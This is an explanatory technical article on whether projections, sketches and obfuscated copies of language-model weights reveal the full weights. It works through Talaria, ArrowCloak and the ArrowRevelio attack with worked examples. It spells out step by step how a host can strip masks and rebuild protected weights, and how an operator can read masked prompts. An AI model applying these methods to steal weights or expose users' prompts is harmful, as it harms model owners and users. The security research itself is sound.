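# Whether compressed or projected views of model weights reveal the full weights

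## Projected and compressed weights, and who gets to see them

A large language model predicts text by passing lists of numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer mostly multiplies these lists by large tables of numbers set during training. The numbers in the tables are called weights, and each table is called a weight matrix. A model's owner can publish the weights, keep them secret, or share something derived from them, such as a compressed copy, a scrambled copy, or a list of weighted sums. Here, a view is whatever the owner shares, and the observer is whoever receives it. Researchers in security and machine learning disagree about whether an observer can recover the full weights from a view.

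A layer takes a list of numbers x, which represents a piece of text, and multiplies it by a weight matrix W to produce the list xW. Suppose W has the rows (3, 0) and (1, −1) and the input is (1, 2). The first output is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5, and the second is 1×0 + 2×(−1) = −2. Real matrices are far larger. One with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million weights, and a big model has hundreds of matrices.

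Only some of a model's operations involve such a matrix. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the operations of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, by whether they carry private weights and how much arithmetic they need. The private weights are in the query, key and value layers, which prepare each token (a word or part of a word) for comparison with the others, in the output layer that follows the comparison, and in the feed-forward layers. These layers also need a lot of arithmetic. So does comparing the tokens, but that step multiplies the model's intermediate results by one another and needs no stored matrix. The remaining operations, such as rescaling numbers to a standard range, need little arithmetic.

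### Why an owner would show part of a secret

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the policy research organisation RAND, explains why the weights deserve more protection than most other parts of a model. Anyone who wants to reproduce them without stealing them needs the computing power, data and algorithms that went into training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with a copy of the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough hardware to run it, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and can then use the model without restriction or monitoring. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the weights can also reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them.

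A mistake about who gets to see the weights cannot be undone. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in a July 2026 statement on open-weights models that nobody can withdraw weights once they are released, and that it is very difficult to apply guardrails and monitoring to them.

*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a dilemma for developers. If customers can reach a model only through the owner's servers, they must send their private data to the provider. Full release protects their privacy, but the developer loses control of the model. A partial or altered release is an attempt to keep some privacy and some control. Most of the relevant proposals come from three settings, which differ in what the observer needs the view for.

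In the first, the observer is a client who wants answers from a model in the cloud but does not want the cloud operator to read the prompt. The client adds a random mask to its numbers before sending them. The cloud multiplies the masked numbers by W, and the client must then subtract the mask times W from the result. Because the client does not have W, the cloud supplies help terms in advance. These are the products of W with a fixed set of known vectors, from which the client builds all its masks. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Talaria that works along these lines. If a column had only one weight, a help term would reveal it, since a client who knows that 4w = 12 knows that w = 3. But a real column has thousands of weights, and the client gets fewer help terms than there are unknowns.

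A verifier, by contrast, wants evidence about which model a developer trained, and on what data. At each step of training, the developer can take a small set of weighted sums of the weights and publish a fingerprint of them, so that a later swap of models would be detectable. Liu and Sharma (2026) built such a system in *Training Witnesses*. Their verifier already holds the starting weights and the final model, so little is left to keep secret from it except the steps in between. Keeping the weights secret would matter more if an inspector had to check a closed model without ever receiving it.

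The third observer is a host, who operates the machine the model runs on, which may be a customer's own device. The machine may contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the hardware whose contents the host cannot read. The TEE on an ordinary device is too small and slow for a whole language model, so the heavy multiplications run on a graphics processor (GPU), whose memory the host can inspect. To protect the weights, the owner transforms them before they reach the GPU and keeps the keys to the transformation in the TEE. With the small matrix above, whose columns are (3, 1) and (0, −1), the transformation might triple the first column, double the second and swap them. The host then sees (0, −2) and (9, 3), and the TEE swaps and rescales the GPU's results to recover the true ones. ArrowCloak is a more elaborate scheme of this kind, which Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) set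 out to break in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*.

Zhou and colleagues find that adding a random number to every weight is secure but useless. To correct the GPU's answer, the TEE would have to multiply the input by the whole table of random numbers, which is as much work as the multiplication being offloaded. Practical masks therefore need some structure that lets the TEE remove them with less computation, and an attacker can look for the same structure.

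A client or a verifier receives fewer numbers than the matrix contains, so it must be missing some information about the weights unless it has that information from elsewhere. The host typically receives as many numbers as there are weights, but it doesn't know the keys.

### The terms

A projection, or sketch, is the product MW, where M is a matrix that the observer knows. W has d rows and M has m, with m smaller than d. Mathematicians usually use the word "projection" in a narrower sense. For example, if M is the single row (1, 1) and W is the two-by-two matrix above, then MW = (4, −1), and the observer has the sum of each column instead of its two entries. MW is also what the layer would return if given the rows of M as inputs, so an observer who has a projection has the layer's exact outputs for m known inputs.

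The null space of M is the set of directions that M maps to zero. For M = (1, 1), it consists of the multiples of (1, −1), because 1 − 1 = 0. Moving a column of W along such a direction leaves the projection unchanged. For example, the columns (3, 1) and (10, −6) both add up to 4. A matrix with m rows and d columns always has at least d − m independent directions in its null space. If d is 4,096 and m is 1,024, each column of W can move in at least 3,072 independent directions without changing what the observer sees.

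The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank one, since the second row is twice the first, while the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (1, −1) has rank two. Low rank matters because it reduces the number of unknowns. A d-by-d matrix of rank r is the product of a d-by-r table and an r-by-d table, which have 2dr numbers in total. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, that is about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent of the original 16.8 million.

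Few trained matrices have exactly low rank, but many are close to a low-rank matrix. The standard way to find that matrix is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces at right angles to one another, each with a size called its singular value. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1. The piece with singular value 3 has 1.5 in all four entries, and the piece with singular value 1 has 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 off it.

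Dropping the smaller pieces gives a low-rank approximation. Here only the matrix of 1.5s would remain. Every entry is off by 0.5, but the sum of the squared entries is still nine tenths of the original's. No other rank-one matrix has a smaller squared error. Attackers also use the decomposition. Liu and colleagues run it on the weights that a host can see to estimate the mask and remove it.

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small set of permitted values. On a grid with steps of 0.5, the weights 0.37, −1.12 and 0.81 become 0.5, −1 and 1. The original might have used 16 or 32 bits per weight, while a four-bit format allows only 16 values. An observer who sees 0.5 in the rounded copy knows the original weight lay between 0.25 and 0.75.

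These views leave out very different information. A projection fixes some combinations of the weights exactly and puts no limit on others. A quantized copy gives an approximate value for every weight, and a low-rank approximation gives the main directions of the matrix without the finer detail. A good four-bit copy often performs nearly as well as the original, so an observer who receives one has most of what a thief would want and may not bother to recover the missing digits. An observer who has only a projection must fill in the missing information to get a working model.

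### Three weights and two equations

A small example illustrates most of the argument. Let the secret be one column of a weight matrix, w = (2, −1, 3), and let M have the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The observer knows M and receives Mw. The first row gives 2 + 3 = 5 and the second gives −1 + 3 = 2, so the observer sees (5, 2).

Write the unknown column as (a, b, c). The observer has two equations:

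a + c = 5

b + c = 2

There are three unknowns, so one of them stays free. The null space of M consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −1), because each row of M multiplied by that vector gives 1 − 1 = 0. Every column that fits the view therefore has the form

(2 + t, −1 + t, 3 − t)

for some number t. The true column is the case t = 0. With t = 1 the column is (3, 0, 2), and with t = −10 it is (−8, −11, 13), and both would have produced exactly the same 5 and 2. A faster computer does not help, because the view contains nothing that could tell the candidates apart.

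Now suppose the observer also knows that the owner stores every weight as −1, 2 or 3. This is a structural prior, meaning outside knowledge about the form of the weights. The first entry, 2 + t, is an allowed value only if t is −3, 0 or 1. The second, −1 + t, is allowed only if t is 0, 3 or 4. Only t = 0 satisfies both, and it makes the third entry 3, which is also allowed. The observer can therefore recover the whole column exactly, even though the view alone fits infinitely many columns.

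A prior does not always identify the weights. Had the secret been (2, 2, 3), the observer would have seen 5 and 5, which (3, 3, 2) also produces. Of the 27 possible columns with those three values, the observer could identify 21 from their views through M. The other six form three pairs, and both columns in a pair give the same view. With a weaker prior, in which the observer knows only that the weights are whole numbers between −3 and 3, the original view of 5 and 2 leaves two candidates, (2, −1, 3) and (3, 0, 2). Whether a prior identifies the weights or only narrows the candidates depends on the prior, the matrix M and the particular weights.

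In their own analysis of Talaria, Huang and colleagues prove in general that a projection with fewer rows than W cannot single out the true weights if the observer has no prior knowledge of them. They add that side information, such as sparsity (most entries are zero), low rank or quantization, could make the answer unique. The disagreement is over how much an observer of a real model knows beforehand, not over the algebra. The observer could know a lot, because many private models started as a public checkpoint, a set of openly available weights that the owner then trained further, and the observer can download the same checkpoint.

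An observer with no prior can still guess the column in the example. A natural guess is the column with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit, which is t = 2/3, or about (2.67, −0.33, 2.33). Each entry is off by two thirds. On the input (1, 0, 1), the guess still gives the right output, 5, because that input is one of the rows of M. On the input (1, 1, −1), it gives 0, where the true column gives −2. Whether the guess is a leak depends on which inputs matter and how much error the observer can tolerate.

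Researchers have defended three positions on whether projected or compressed weights reveal the full weights. In the case of Talaria, Huang and colleagues argue that a projection with fewer rows than the weight matrix keeps the weights secret because infinitely many matrices fit it, as long as the observer gets no further projections and has no strong prior. The second position is that observers can often recover the weights anyway, because real weights and practical masks have structure. Liu and colleagues used a public checkpoint to rebuild ArrowCloak-protected text and image classifiers, and the rebuilt models gave the same output as the originals on 94 to 99.5 per cent of test inputs. The third position is that the answer depends on what counts as a leak. Yang and colleagues define separate tests for rebuilding the weights, for running the model with fewer resources than the owner intended,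 and for identifying which of two candidate sets of weights produced a release.

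## The case that a projection keeps the weights secret

Talaria is the best test of this position because its protocol requires handing over a projection of the weights. Huang and colleagues designed it to hide the client's prompt from the cloud operator and the operator's weights from the client. The operator could instead load a full copy of the model into protected hardware for each client, but that takes too much memory to serve many clients at once. An earlier system, SPD, processes the prompt in protected hardware and generates the response in the cloud. It exposes weights to the client, and in Huang and colleagues' tests an attacker could still reconstruct about 97.5 per cent of the response.

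### How Talaria splits the work

The client's half of the computation runs in a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a TEE in the operator's data centre that holds a whole virtual computer. Before sending a prompt, the client checks a hardware-signed report of which software the CVM is running. The CVM does everything that needs no weights, such as rescaling numbers, comparing tokens and choosing the next word. The operator's ordinary GPUs multiply by W.

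During setup, the CVM draws a random matrix M_pub with m rows and d columns, where m is smaller than d, and sends it to the operator. The operator returns R_pub = M_pub W, which is a projection of W. After that, each multiplication takes four steps:

1. The CVM holds the true input E, a table with one row per token and d columns. It draws a fresh random table M_pvt with m columns and keeps it secret.
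2. It computes the mask M = M_pvt M_pub and sends E + M to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns (E + M)W, which equals EW + MW.
4. The CVM computes M_pvt R_pub, which equals MW, and subtracts it to get EW.

The matrix in the earlier example has rows (3, 0) and (1, −1). If M_pub is the single row (1, 1), then R_pub is (4, −1). Suppose the input is (1, 2) and the CVM draws M_pvt = 3. The mask is then (3, 3), and the GPU receives (4, 5) and returns (17, −5). The CVM subtracts 3 × (4, −1) = (12, −3) to get the correct output, (5, −2).

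The CVM never needs W for any of this. The answers are also exact. With the random seed fixed, Huang and colleagues got the same responses with and without Talaria on all four of their datasets.

### Why the projection does not determine the weights

Huang and colleagues state that infinitely many matrices fit the view of an observer who knows nothing about W beyond M_pub and R_pub. Because m is smaller than d, the null space of M_pub contains a nonzero vector z. For any column w of W and any number t, M_pub(w + tz) = M_pub w + t(M_pub z) = M_pub w, so each value of t gives a different column but the same view. Conversely, if two matrices give the same view, M_pub maps every column of their difference to zero. The matrices that fit are therefore exactly W plus any matrix whose columns all lie in the null space of M_pub.

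Most encryption relies on a calculation that nobody knows how to do quickly. This argument has no such assumption.

Suppose d = 4,096 and m = 512. The operator releases 512 × 4,096 = 2,097,152 numbers computed from a matrix of 16,777,216 weights. The matrices consistent with these numbers form a space with 3,584 × 4,096 = 14,680,064 dimensions.

The observer can still guess the matrix with the smallest sum of squares that fits the projection, as in the three-weight example. This minimum-norm guess keeps the part of each column that lies along the rows of M_pub and sets the rest to zero. For a random M_pub, the part it keeps has on average m/d, or one eighth, of the column's squared length. The other seven eighths are error, so the relative error is about √(7/8), or 0.94. Guessing zero for every weight would give a relative error of 1, so the projection improves the guess only slightly. On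 a random input, the layer's output would have about the same relative error.

If the weights were independent draws from a bell curve, the visible part of a column would carry no information about the hidden part, so no other guess would do better on average. Trained weights are not independent draws, and much of the disagreement is about how far an observer can exploit this to infer the hidden part.

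Huang and colleagues attach five conditions to their guarantee:

- The operator releases only one sketch of each matrix, with a fixed M_pub, because several different sketches could together determine W.
- The client cannot read the intermediate numbers inside the CVM. With enough pairs of true inputs E and true outputs EW, it could solve for W.
- Different weight matrices have independently drawn M_pub matrices.
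- The arithmetic is on real numbers. A system that stores weights as integers in a finite range would need a separate check of the rank and the null space.
- Nobody outside has a strong structural prior on W.

The second condition makes the proposition much less important in practice. The CVM stores R_pub, but it also handles E and EW for every token. A client who could read all of its memory would soon have enough pairs to solve for W, and a client who could read none of it would not see R_pub either. The algebra therefore protects the weights only when a client obtains the stored R_pub but not the live computation, and in all other cases their secrecy depends on the hardware.

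### How much information a projection carries

The proposition shows that an observer can't be certain of W, but the observer could still know a great deal about it. Zhou, Lafferty and Wasserman (2007) tried to measure how much in *Compressed Regression*. In their example, a company holds a table X with n records and p attributes and wants outsiders to run statistics on it without seeing anyone's record. The company multiplies X by a random matrix Φ with m rows and publishes the resulting m weighted sums of records. The algebra is the same as Talaria's, with X in place of W and Φ in place of M_pub. The protocol keeps Φ private, but *Compressed Regression* derives its bounds for an observer who knows Φ, which is the case that matters here.

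They use mutual information, which measures in bits how much observing one quantity reveals about another. They divide the total by the number of entries in X and conclude that the information per entry is at most of order m/n, which shrinks towards zero if m grows much more slowly than n.

The bound has two versions. In one, the company also adds random noise to the published sums, and the information per entry is at most (m/n) log(1 + P/γ²), where P limits the average squared entry of X and γ² is the variance of the noise. If m/n = 1/8 and the noise has a hundredth of the signal's variance, the bound is about 0.83 bits per entry.

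Talaria adds no noise to R_pub, and could not do so without giving up exact answers, so the relevant version of the bound is the other one, (m/2n) log(2πeP). Its proof has a mistake. One step takes the uncertainty that remains about the published sums, once X and Φ are known, to be zero. That would be correct if the sums could take only a finite set of values, but the proof treats them as continuous, and its measure of uncertainty for continuous quantities is minus infinity when the value is known exactly. With the correct value, the bound is infinite and rules nothing out.

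The formula fails for weights of around 0.02, a common size in language models. These weights give P = 0.0004, and for m/n = 1/8 the formula then allows at most −0.45 bits of mutual information per entry, but mutual information cannot be negative.

Counting bits can still justify the m/n scaling, since computers store numbers with limited precision. If the operator stores each of the 2,097,152 numbers in R_pub with 16 bits, the whole sketch has about 33.6 million bits, so it can carry at most 2 bits of information for each of the 16.8 million weights. If the weights have 16 bits each, the sketch is far too small to specify them all.

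But exposure can be very uneven even if it averages 2 bits per weight. If M_pub picked out the first 512 rows of W, the observer would know those rows perfectly and the other 3,584 not at all, and the average would be the same. A random M_pub avoids this by mixing all the rows together. *Differential Privacy with Compression* (2009) studies the same kind of random projection under differential privacy, which, unlike an average, limits how much anyone can learn from a change to any single entry.

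An observer can still learn something useful when the average is small. *Compressed Regression* was meant to let outsiders draw correct conclusions from the compressed table, and part of its proof shows that a random projection approximately preserves the lengths of columns and the angles between them. For a weight matrix and a Gaussian M_pub with 512 rows, an observer could typically estimate the length of each column to within about 3 per cent. The observer would therefore learn some of the matrix's geometry but not the individual weights. Zhou, Lafferty and Wasserman also point out that sparse data would be at risk, because compressed sensing methods can reconstruct it from a few random measurements.

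### An earlier system that sketched weights

Before Talaria, Zhang and Wang (2021) gave clients sketched weights to protect training data, in *Matrix Sketching for Secure Collaborative Machine Learning*. In collaborative learning, a server sends the current weights to many clients, each client computes an update from its private data, and the server averages the updates. A malicious client can subtract one round's weights from the next round's to get the average update. It can then remove its own contribution and use what remains to infer information about other clients' data.

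In double-blind collaborative learning, the server sends clients WS instead of W. S is a random matrix with fewer columns than W, so WS is a projection of W from the right. The server draws a new S every round, and the clients know S because they must apply it to their own inputs.

A client can still estimate the update from two consecutive sketches, but only poorly. The weights are much larger than the change between rounds, so sketching them introduces distortion that is much larger than the change too. Zhang and Wang prove this for one natural estimator. In their tests, a second estimator, which amounts to subtracting the minimum-norm guesses for the two rounds, also gave estimates far from the true updates. In a test on photographs of faces, an attacking client tried to infer whether a batch of another client's photos included Africans. The attacker was always right without sketching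 but did no better than chance with it. An attacker who controlled the server still scored 0.726, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

This is decent evidence that sketching hides small changes in the weights, but Zhang and Wang did not test whether a client could rebuild the full weights. Their design would be a risky way to hide those. In their image-classification experiments on the MNIST dataset, S had half as many columns as W, so two rounds gave a client as many equations as unknowns, although the weights changed a little between rounds. Talaria's first condition rules out this kind of repeated release. Zhang and Wang also say that their theorem does not cover every way of estimating the update, and that they could not prove a stronger bound that would.

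### The masks protect only part of the prompt

A small m in Talaria reveals less information about W, because M_pub has fewer rows. But the CVM also builds every mask from those rows, and the operator knows them because it had to multiply them by W.

In the two-by-two example, the GPU received (4, 5). The operator knows that M_pub is (1, 1), so the mask must have added the same number to both entries. The second entry of the true input is therefore one more than the first, whatever the mask was, and the input was indeed (1, 2).

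A mask moves the input only along the m rows of M_pub. The operator can project the masked input onto the d − m directions at right angles to those rows, where the mask is zero, and recover the input's components there exactly. With d = 4,096 and m = 512, the operator recovers the components along 3,584 of the 4,096 directions. Drawing a fresh M_pvt for every token does not prevent this, because every mask lies in the same known space.

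The client, meanwhile, has the exact products of W with the m rows of M_pub. Every direction is therefore exposed to one party or the other. Where the masks hide the input from the operator, the client has information about the weights, and where the client has none, the operator can read the input. For d = 4,096, the choice of m works out as follows:

| Rows in M_pub (m) | Relative error of the client's minimum-norm guess at W | Directions of each input that the operator can read |
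|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.94 | 3,584 |
| 2,048 | 0.71 | 2,048 |
| 3,584 | 0.35 | 512 |
| 4,095 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 4,096 | 0 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues describe the attack on the prompt in an appendix on hiding the client's data. They write that the masks must span the full space, because otherwise an adversary could project onto the remaining directions and recover information about E exactly. But masks of the form M_pvt M_pub can span the full space only if M_pub has rank d, in which case the client can invert M_pub and compute W from R_pub. The appendix on hiding the weights requires m to be smaller than d, so no choice of m meets both requirements.

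Huang and colleagues' numerical guarantee for the prompt has the same gap. It bounds how well the operator can tell two possible inputs apart, and the bound tightens as the masks get larger. The proof assumes that every entry of the mask is an independent random number, but in the protocol with m = 512, all 4,096 entries of a token's mask come from 512 random numbers. If two inputs differ in any direction that the masks do not cover, the operator can tell them apart however large the masks are. Huang and colleagues note that the bound would need adapting for low-rank masks, which their protocol uses.

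Fresh masks that spanned the full space would each need a new product MW, which the CVM cannot compute without W. If the operator supplied these products, the CVM could solve for W after about 4,096 tokens.

### From partial inputs to words

An operator who can read most of an input still has to turn it into text, which looks easy. The simplest attack on disguised prompts, described in *DeepInvert* (2026), compares the disguised numbers with a public table of token representations and picks the closest. *OSNIP* (2026), which proposes another way of hiding prompts, also assumes that a server with the model's weights can run nearest-neighbour searches. Talaria's operator has the weights, so it can build the table itself.

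To attack Talaria, the operator would compute the first layer's input for every token in the vocabulary and remove the part of each input that lies along the rows of M_pub. It would then do the same to the masked input and compare the results. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 models that Huang and colleagues used, the first attention layer's input at each position depends only on the token there, so the operator needs to compute just one input per token. The right token matches up to rounding error. A wrong token matches only if its input differs from the true one by a linear combination of the rows of M_pub, which is extremely unlikely when M_pub is random.

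A large m might not prevent this. Identifying one token out of 150,000 takes about 17 bits, and a handful of unmasked directions could supply that many, unless the masks are so large that rounding error obscures the signal. An m large enough to hide the tokens may give the client nearly all of W.

Requiring independent M_pub matrices for different weight matrices weakens the client's privacy. In an attention layer, the query, key and value matrices all multiply the same input, so the CVM would have to send three copies of it with three different masks. The operator can subtract one copy from another, which cancels the input and leaves a combination of 2m vectors that the operator knows. If 2m is no more than d, the operator can generally solve for the coefficients, work out the masks and recover the whole input. With m = 512, there are 1,024 unknowns and 4,096 equations for each token. Using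 one M_pub and one mask for all three matrices would be safer for the client. It also appears to keep the operator's weights just as secret, because three matrices side by side form one wider matrix, and the proposition applies to each column separately.

Talaria cannot keep M_pub from the operator, and doing so might not be enough anyway. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports attacks on a system called TLG, which builds its noise from a fixed set of K secret vectors. The attackers recovered the space containing the noise in every trial. Increasing K only made the attack take proportionally longer, and building each mask from a random subset of the vectors did not stop it.

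All this is hard to reconcile with Talaria's main result. Huang and colleagues report that Talaria cut the share of prompt tokens an attacker could reconstruct from 97.56 per cent to 1.34 per cent, averaged over four datasets. They count anything above 40 per cent as a plausible reconstruction. The main attack was TokenInfer, which Luo, Yu and Xiao introduced in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025). A model's intermediate numbers form clusters according to the token they came from, and TokenInfer trains a small neural network to recognise these clusters. The second attack, TokenInv, searches for an input that would produce the observed numbers, and the third, SentenceInv, trains a model to write out the original sentence.

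The February 2026 preprint does not describe any of these attackers using M_pub to remove the mask. It also omits the value of m used in the tests and whether the TokenInfer network was trained on masked or unmasked numbers. A network trained only on unmasked numbers would do badly on masked ones even if the masks were easy to remove. The 1.34 per cent figure is therefore evidence about attackers who ignore M_pub, which the operator has no reason to do.

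What the operator learns about the prompt does not weaken the claim about the weights. With m = 512, the sketch still leaves the client with 14,680,064 free dimensions in W. Hiding the weights conflicts with hiding the prompts because Talaria uses the same matrix to sketch W and to mask inputs. An owner who releases a sketch only to let a verifier check the weights has no prompts to hide, and can make m as small as the check allows.

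## The case that transformed weights can still be recovered

A host sees far more of the weights than Talaria's client does, because it receives a transformed copy of every column. The weights' security depends on the transformation, which the TEE must also be able to undo with little computation. In 2025 one group of researchers broke most of the lightweight transformations then available and proposed a stronger one, ArrowCloak. A second group broke ArrowCloak a year later. Their experiments also measure how useful a partial view of the weights is, which is relevant to projections in general.

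### Scaling and shuffling columns

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reviews eight schemes for hiding weights from a host. Seven rely mainly on shuffling the columns of the weight matrix, multiplying them by secret numbers, or both. The eighth, GroupCover, mixes columns together, and the TEE needs much more computation to separate them.

Shuffling and scaling columns does not change their directions. This is a serious weakness if the private model started as a public checkpoint, because fine-tuning barely changes the directions either. Wang and colleagues measured the change with cosine distance, which is 0 for two columns that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles. On average, a fine-tuned column was 0.0006 away from its public original. The next-closest public column was 0.80 away, and a random one was 0.995 away.

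The ArrowMatch attack pairs each column that the host sees with the public column closest to it in direction, which undoes the shuffle. The attacker then rescales each column to the length of its public match and trains the rebuilt model on examples labelled by the private model. This set of examples is less than 1 per cent of the size of the original training set.

In the earlier example, the private matrix had columns (3, 1) and (0, −1), and the host saw (0, −2) and (9, 3). Suppose the public checkpoint has columns (2.9, 1.1) and (0.1, −1). The cosine distance from (9, 3) is less than 0.001 to (2.9, 1.1) and about 1.2 to (0.1, −1), so (9, 3) clearly matches (2.9, 1.1). Shrinking (9, 3) to the length of (2.9, 1.1) gives about (2.94, 0.98), which is closer to the private column than the public column is.

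One test used BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, fine-tuned on SST-2 to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The private model got 91.86 per cent of sentences right. Against five defences, ArrowMatch produced models that scored between 90.4 and 91.7 per cent. An attacker with the same labelled data but no view of the private weights got 55.28 per cent.

Designers of the earlier schemes had often tested them against an attacker who starts training directly from the scrambled weights. Wang and colleagues repeated that attack on the same BERT model and got about 50 per cent accuracy, which is no better than guessing. The schemes stopped this attack but failed against an attacker who knew where the model came from.

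One defence, TSQP, trains the private model to be unlike the public checkpoint. ArrowMatch still reached 91.06 per cent against it. The owner can't move the weights too far from the checkpoint without making the model perform worse.

### ArrowCloak adds a shared mask

ArrowCloak is Wang and colleagues' own attempt to hide the directions. For a matrix with columns w₁ to w_d, the owner draws secret numbers k₁ to k_d and computes a single mask direction:

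v = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + … + k_d w_d

The owner then replaces each column wᵢ with

pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

where pᵢ and qᵢ are also secret, and shuffles the results.

To correct the GPU's answer for an input x, the TEE computes the number xv. It then subtracts qᵢ times that number from output i and divides the result by pᵢ. The TEE uses the same xv for every column, so the correction takes very little computation. Liu and colleagues calculate that for BERT it takes 0.2 per cent of the arithmetic needed to run the protected multiplications inside the TEE.

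In the two-column example, let both k's be 1, so v = (3, 0). With p = 3 and q = 20, the first column becomes 3 × (3, 1) + 20 × (3, 0) = (69, 3). With p = 2 and q = 50, the second becomes (150, −2). Both now point almost in the direction of (1, 0), so ArrowMatch would pair both with the first public column and get one of them wrong.

Across 12 combinations of model and task, the ArrowMatch attack on ArrowCloak's masking did on average only 1.10 times as well as an attacker who saw no private weights. But on SST-2, the BERT model it rebuilt scored 73.51 per cent, well above the 55.28 per cent from labelled data alone, so the mask still leaked some information about the weights.

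### How ArrowRevelio removes the mask

The weakness is that every column gets a multiple of the same vector v. A single column is hard to interpret because both v and the multiple are unknown, but the host has hundreds of these columns. The added parts form a rank-one matrix, even after the columns are shuffled.

ArrowRevelio, the attack by Liu and colleagues, has four steps:

1. Subtract the average column from every column the host sees, run a singular value decomposition on the result, and take the leading direction as an estimate of the direction of v.
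2. Remove that direction from the host's columns and from the public checkpoint's columns.
3. Compare what remains, and choose the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity.
4. For each pair, fit the scale and the amount of mask by least squares, then subtract the mask and divide by the scale.

The first step works because the mask is much larger than the weights. In the released code, each k is a random whole number from 0 to 4, so v is a weighted sum of most of the matrix's columns. If a matrix has 768 columns pointing in unrelated directions, v is about 68 times as long as a typical column, and the owner then multiplies it by qᵢ. The weights therefore barely disturb the mask's direction. In the BERT, GPT-2 and vision models that Liu and colleagues checked, the estimated direction was never more than 0.032 degrees from the true one. A smaller mask would be harder to find, but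 it would move each column only slightly, so the column would still point in nearly the same direction as its public counterpart.

To see why the second step works, let u be a vector of length one along v. The matrix P = I − uuᵀ removes everything along u, so Pv = 0, and

P(pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv) = pᵢPwᵢ

Once the mask is removed, the attacker has an exact projection of the private column, up to a scale factor. If the column has 768 entries, the projection covers 767 of its 768 dimensions. The attacker can compare it with the same projection of the public checkpoint's weights, which fine-tuning has barely changed.

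In the two-dimensional example, removing the horizontal direction leaves 3 and −2 from the host's columns and 1.1 and −1 from the public ones. The attacker can match the columns by their signs. But each column has only one number left, and the attacker must use it to estimate the scale, so the rebuilt columns equal the public ones and the attacker learns only how the columns were shuffled. With 767 numbers left per column and one scale to estimate, the rebuilt columns keep almost all of the private changes.

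The attacker needs no queries to the private model and no labelled data. On BERT the attack took about 11.5 seconds.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on six pairs of model and task, covering classification, medical image segmentation and image generation, and it matched between 99.92 and 100 per cent of columns correctly. The rebuilt BERT classifier agreed with the original on 99.54 per cent of test inputs, and a rebuilt GPT-2 classifier on 97.94 per cent. A vision model that sorts pictures into 100 classes had the lowest agreement of any classifier, 94.39 per cent, but this is arguably the most impressive of the three results because chance agreement would be about 1 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for the two text classifiers.

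The rebuilt segmentation model, which outlines polyps in medical images, agreed with the original on 98.35 per cent of its output, but much of such an image is background, so a model that found no polyps might also agree often. Its Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline, is more informative, and it fell only from 89.61 to 87.58. The two rebuilt image generators matched their originals much less closely. The reported errors correspond to a typical difference of 12 per cent of the full brightness range for the model that draws jewellery and 19 per cent for the one that draws emoji. In six sample pictures, however, the rebuilt emoji model kept the original's main subject and differed only in the details.

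Liu and colleagues also do not explain how the attacker gets a classifier's last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into an answer such as "positive". Owners usually train this layer from scratch, so the public checkpoint contains no counterpart to match it with. The paper lists the layer among BERT's protected layers in one experiment but appears to leave it out of the counts for the other two classifiers. If the tests reused the original's last layer, the agreement figures are higher than a host could achieve with no labelled data. I still don't expect the missing layer to protect ArrowCloak, since it is tiny and a host could probably train a replacement on a few hundred labelled examples.

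### Why the hardness argument failed

Wang and colleagues had argued that nobody could efficiently undo ArrowCloak, because doing so amounts to solving Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. The task in LWE is to find a secret list of numbers s, given a table A of random whole numbers and the result b = As + e, where e is a list of small random errors. All the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Anyone could find s by solving linear equations if there were no errors, but cryptographers believe the errors make the problem hard for suitable parameters.

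ArrowCloak fits this pattern on paper. Let W_host be the matrix that the host sees. It equals WH, where H combines the scaling, masking and shuffling. Then

W_public = W_host H⁻¹ + (W_public − W)

The public checkpoint corresponds to b, the host's matrix to A, H⁻¹ to the secret, and the change from fine-tuning to the error.

But writing a problem in the form of a hard problem does not make it hard, because hard problems can have easy instances, such as factoring 15. A proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could use the same method to break LWE, and Liu and colleagues point out that *Game of Arrows* does not show this.

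They also found that the conversion to whole numbers does not work. Wang and colleagues multiply every matrix by the same large factor and then round. If the equation is 6 = 2 × 3 and the factor is 10, the left side becomes 60 but the right side becomes 20 × 30 = 600, and wrapping around does not fix the mismatch. The wrap-around also matters because, without it, ordinary least squares can often solve LWE.

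Finally, the numbers don't have the distribution that LWE assumes. In LWE the table A is uniformly random and the errors are independent of it. Here the host's matrix and the supposed errors both depend on the private weights, and the secret has a particular structure. Wang and colleagues tested only the errors, checking whether the fine-tuning changes looked like a bell curve and were spread widely enough. BERT passed both tests in all 73 protected layers, and ArrowRevelio still matched every column. Liu and colleagues then built an artificial vision model whose changes were random draws from a bell curve, and the attack matched 99.9 per cent of its columns.

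Chiang and colleagues raised a related objection in the MOSAIC preprint of July 2026. According to Liu and colleagues, they objected that an observer can tell when fresh random noise replaces the fine-tuning changes. In genuine LWE, the errors are already fresh random noise, so replacing them would make no detectable difference. This objection undermines the proof but does not give anyone a way to recover the weights. A scheme with a flawed proof can still be secure, but ArrowRevelio shows that ArrowCloak is not.

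### Masks with more directions

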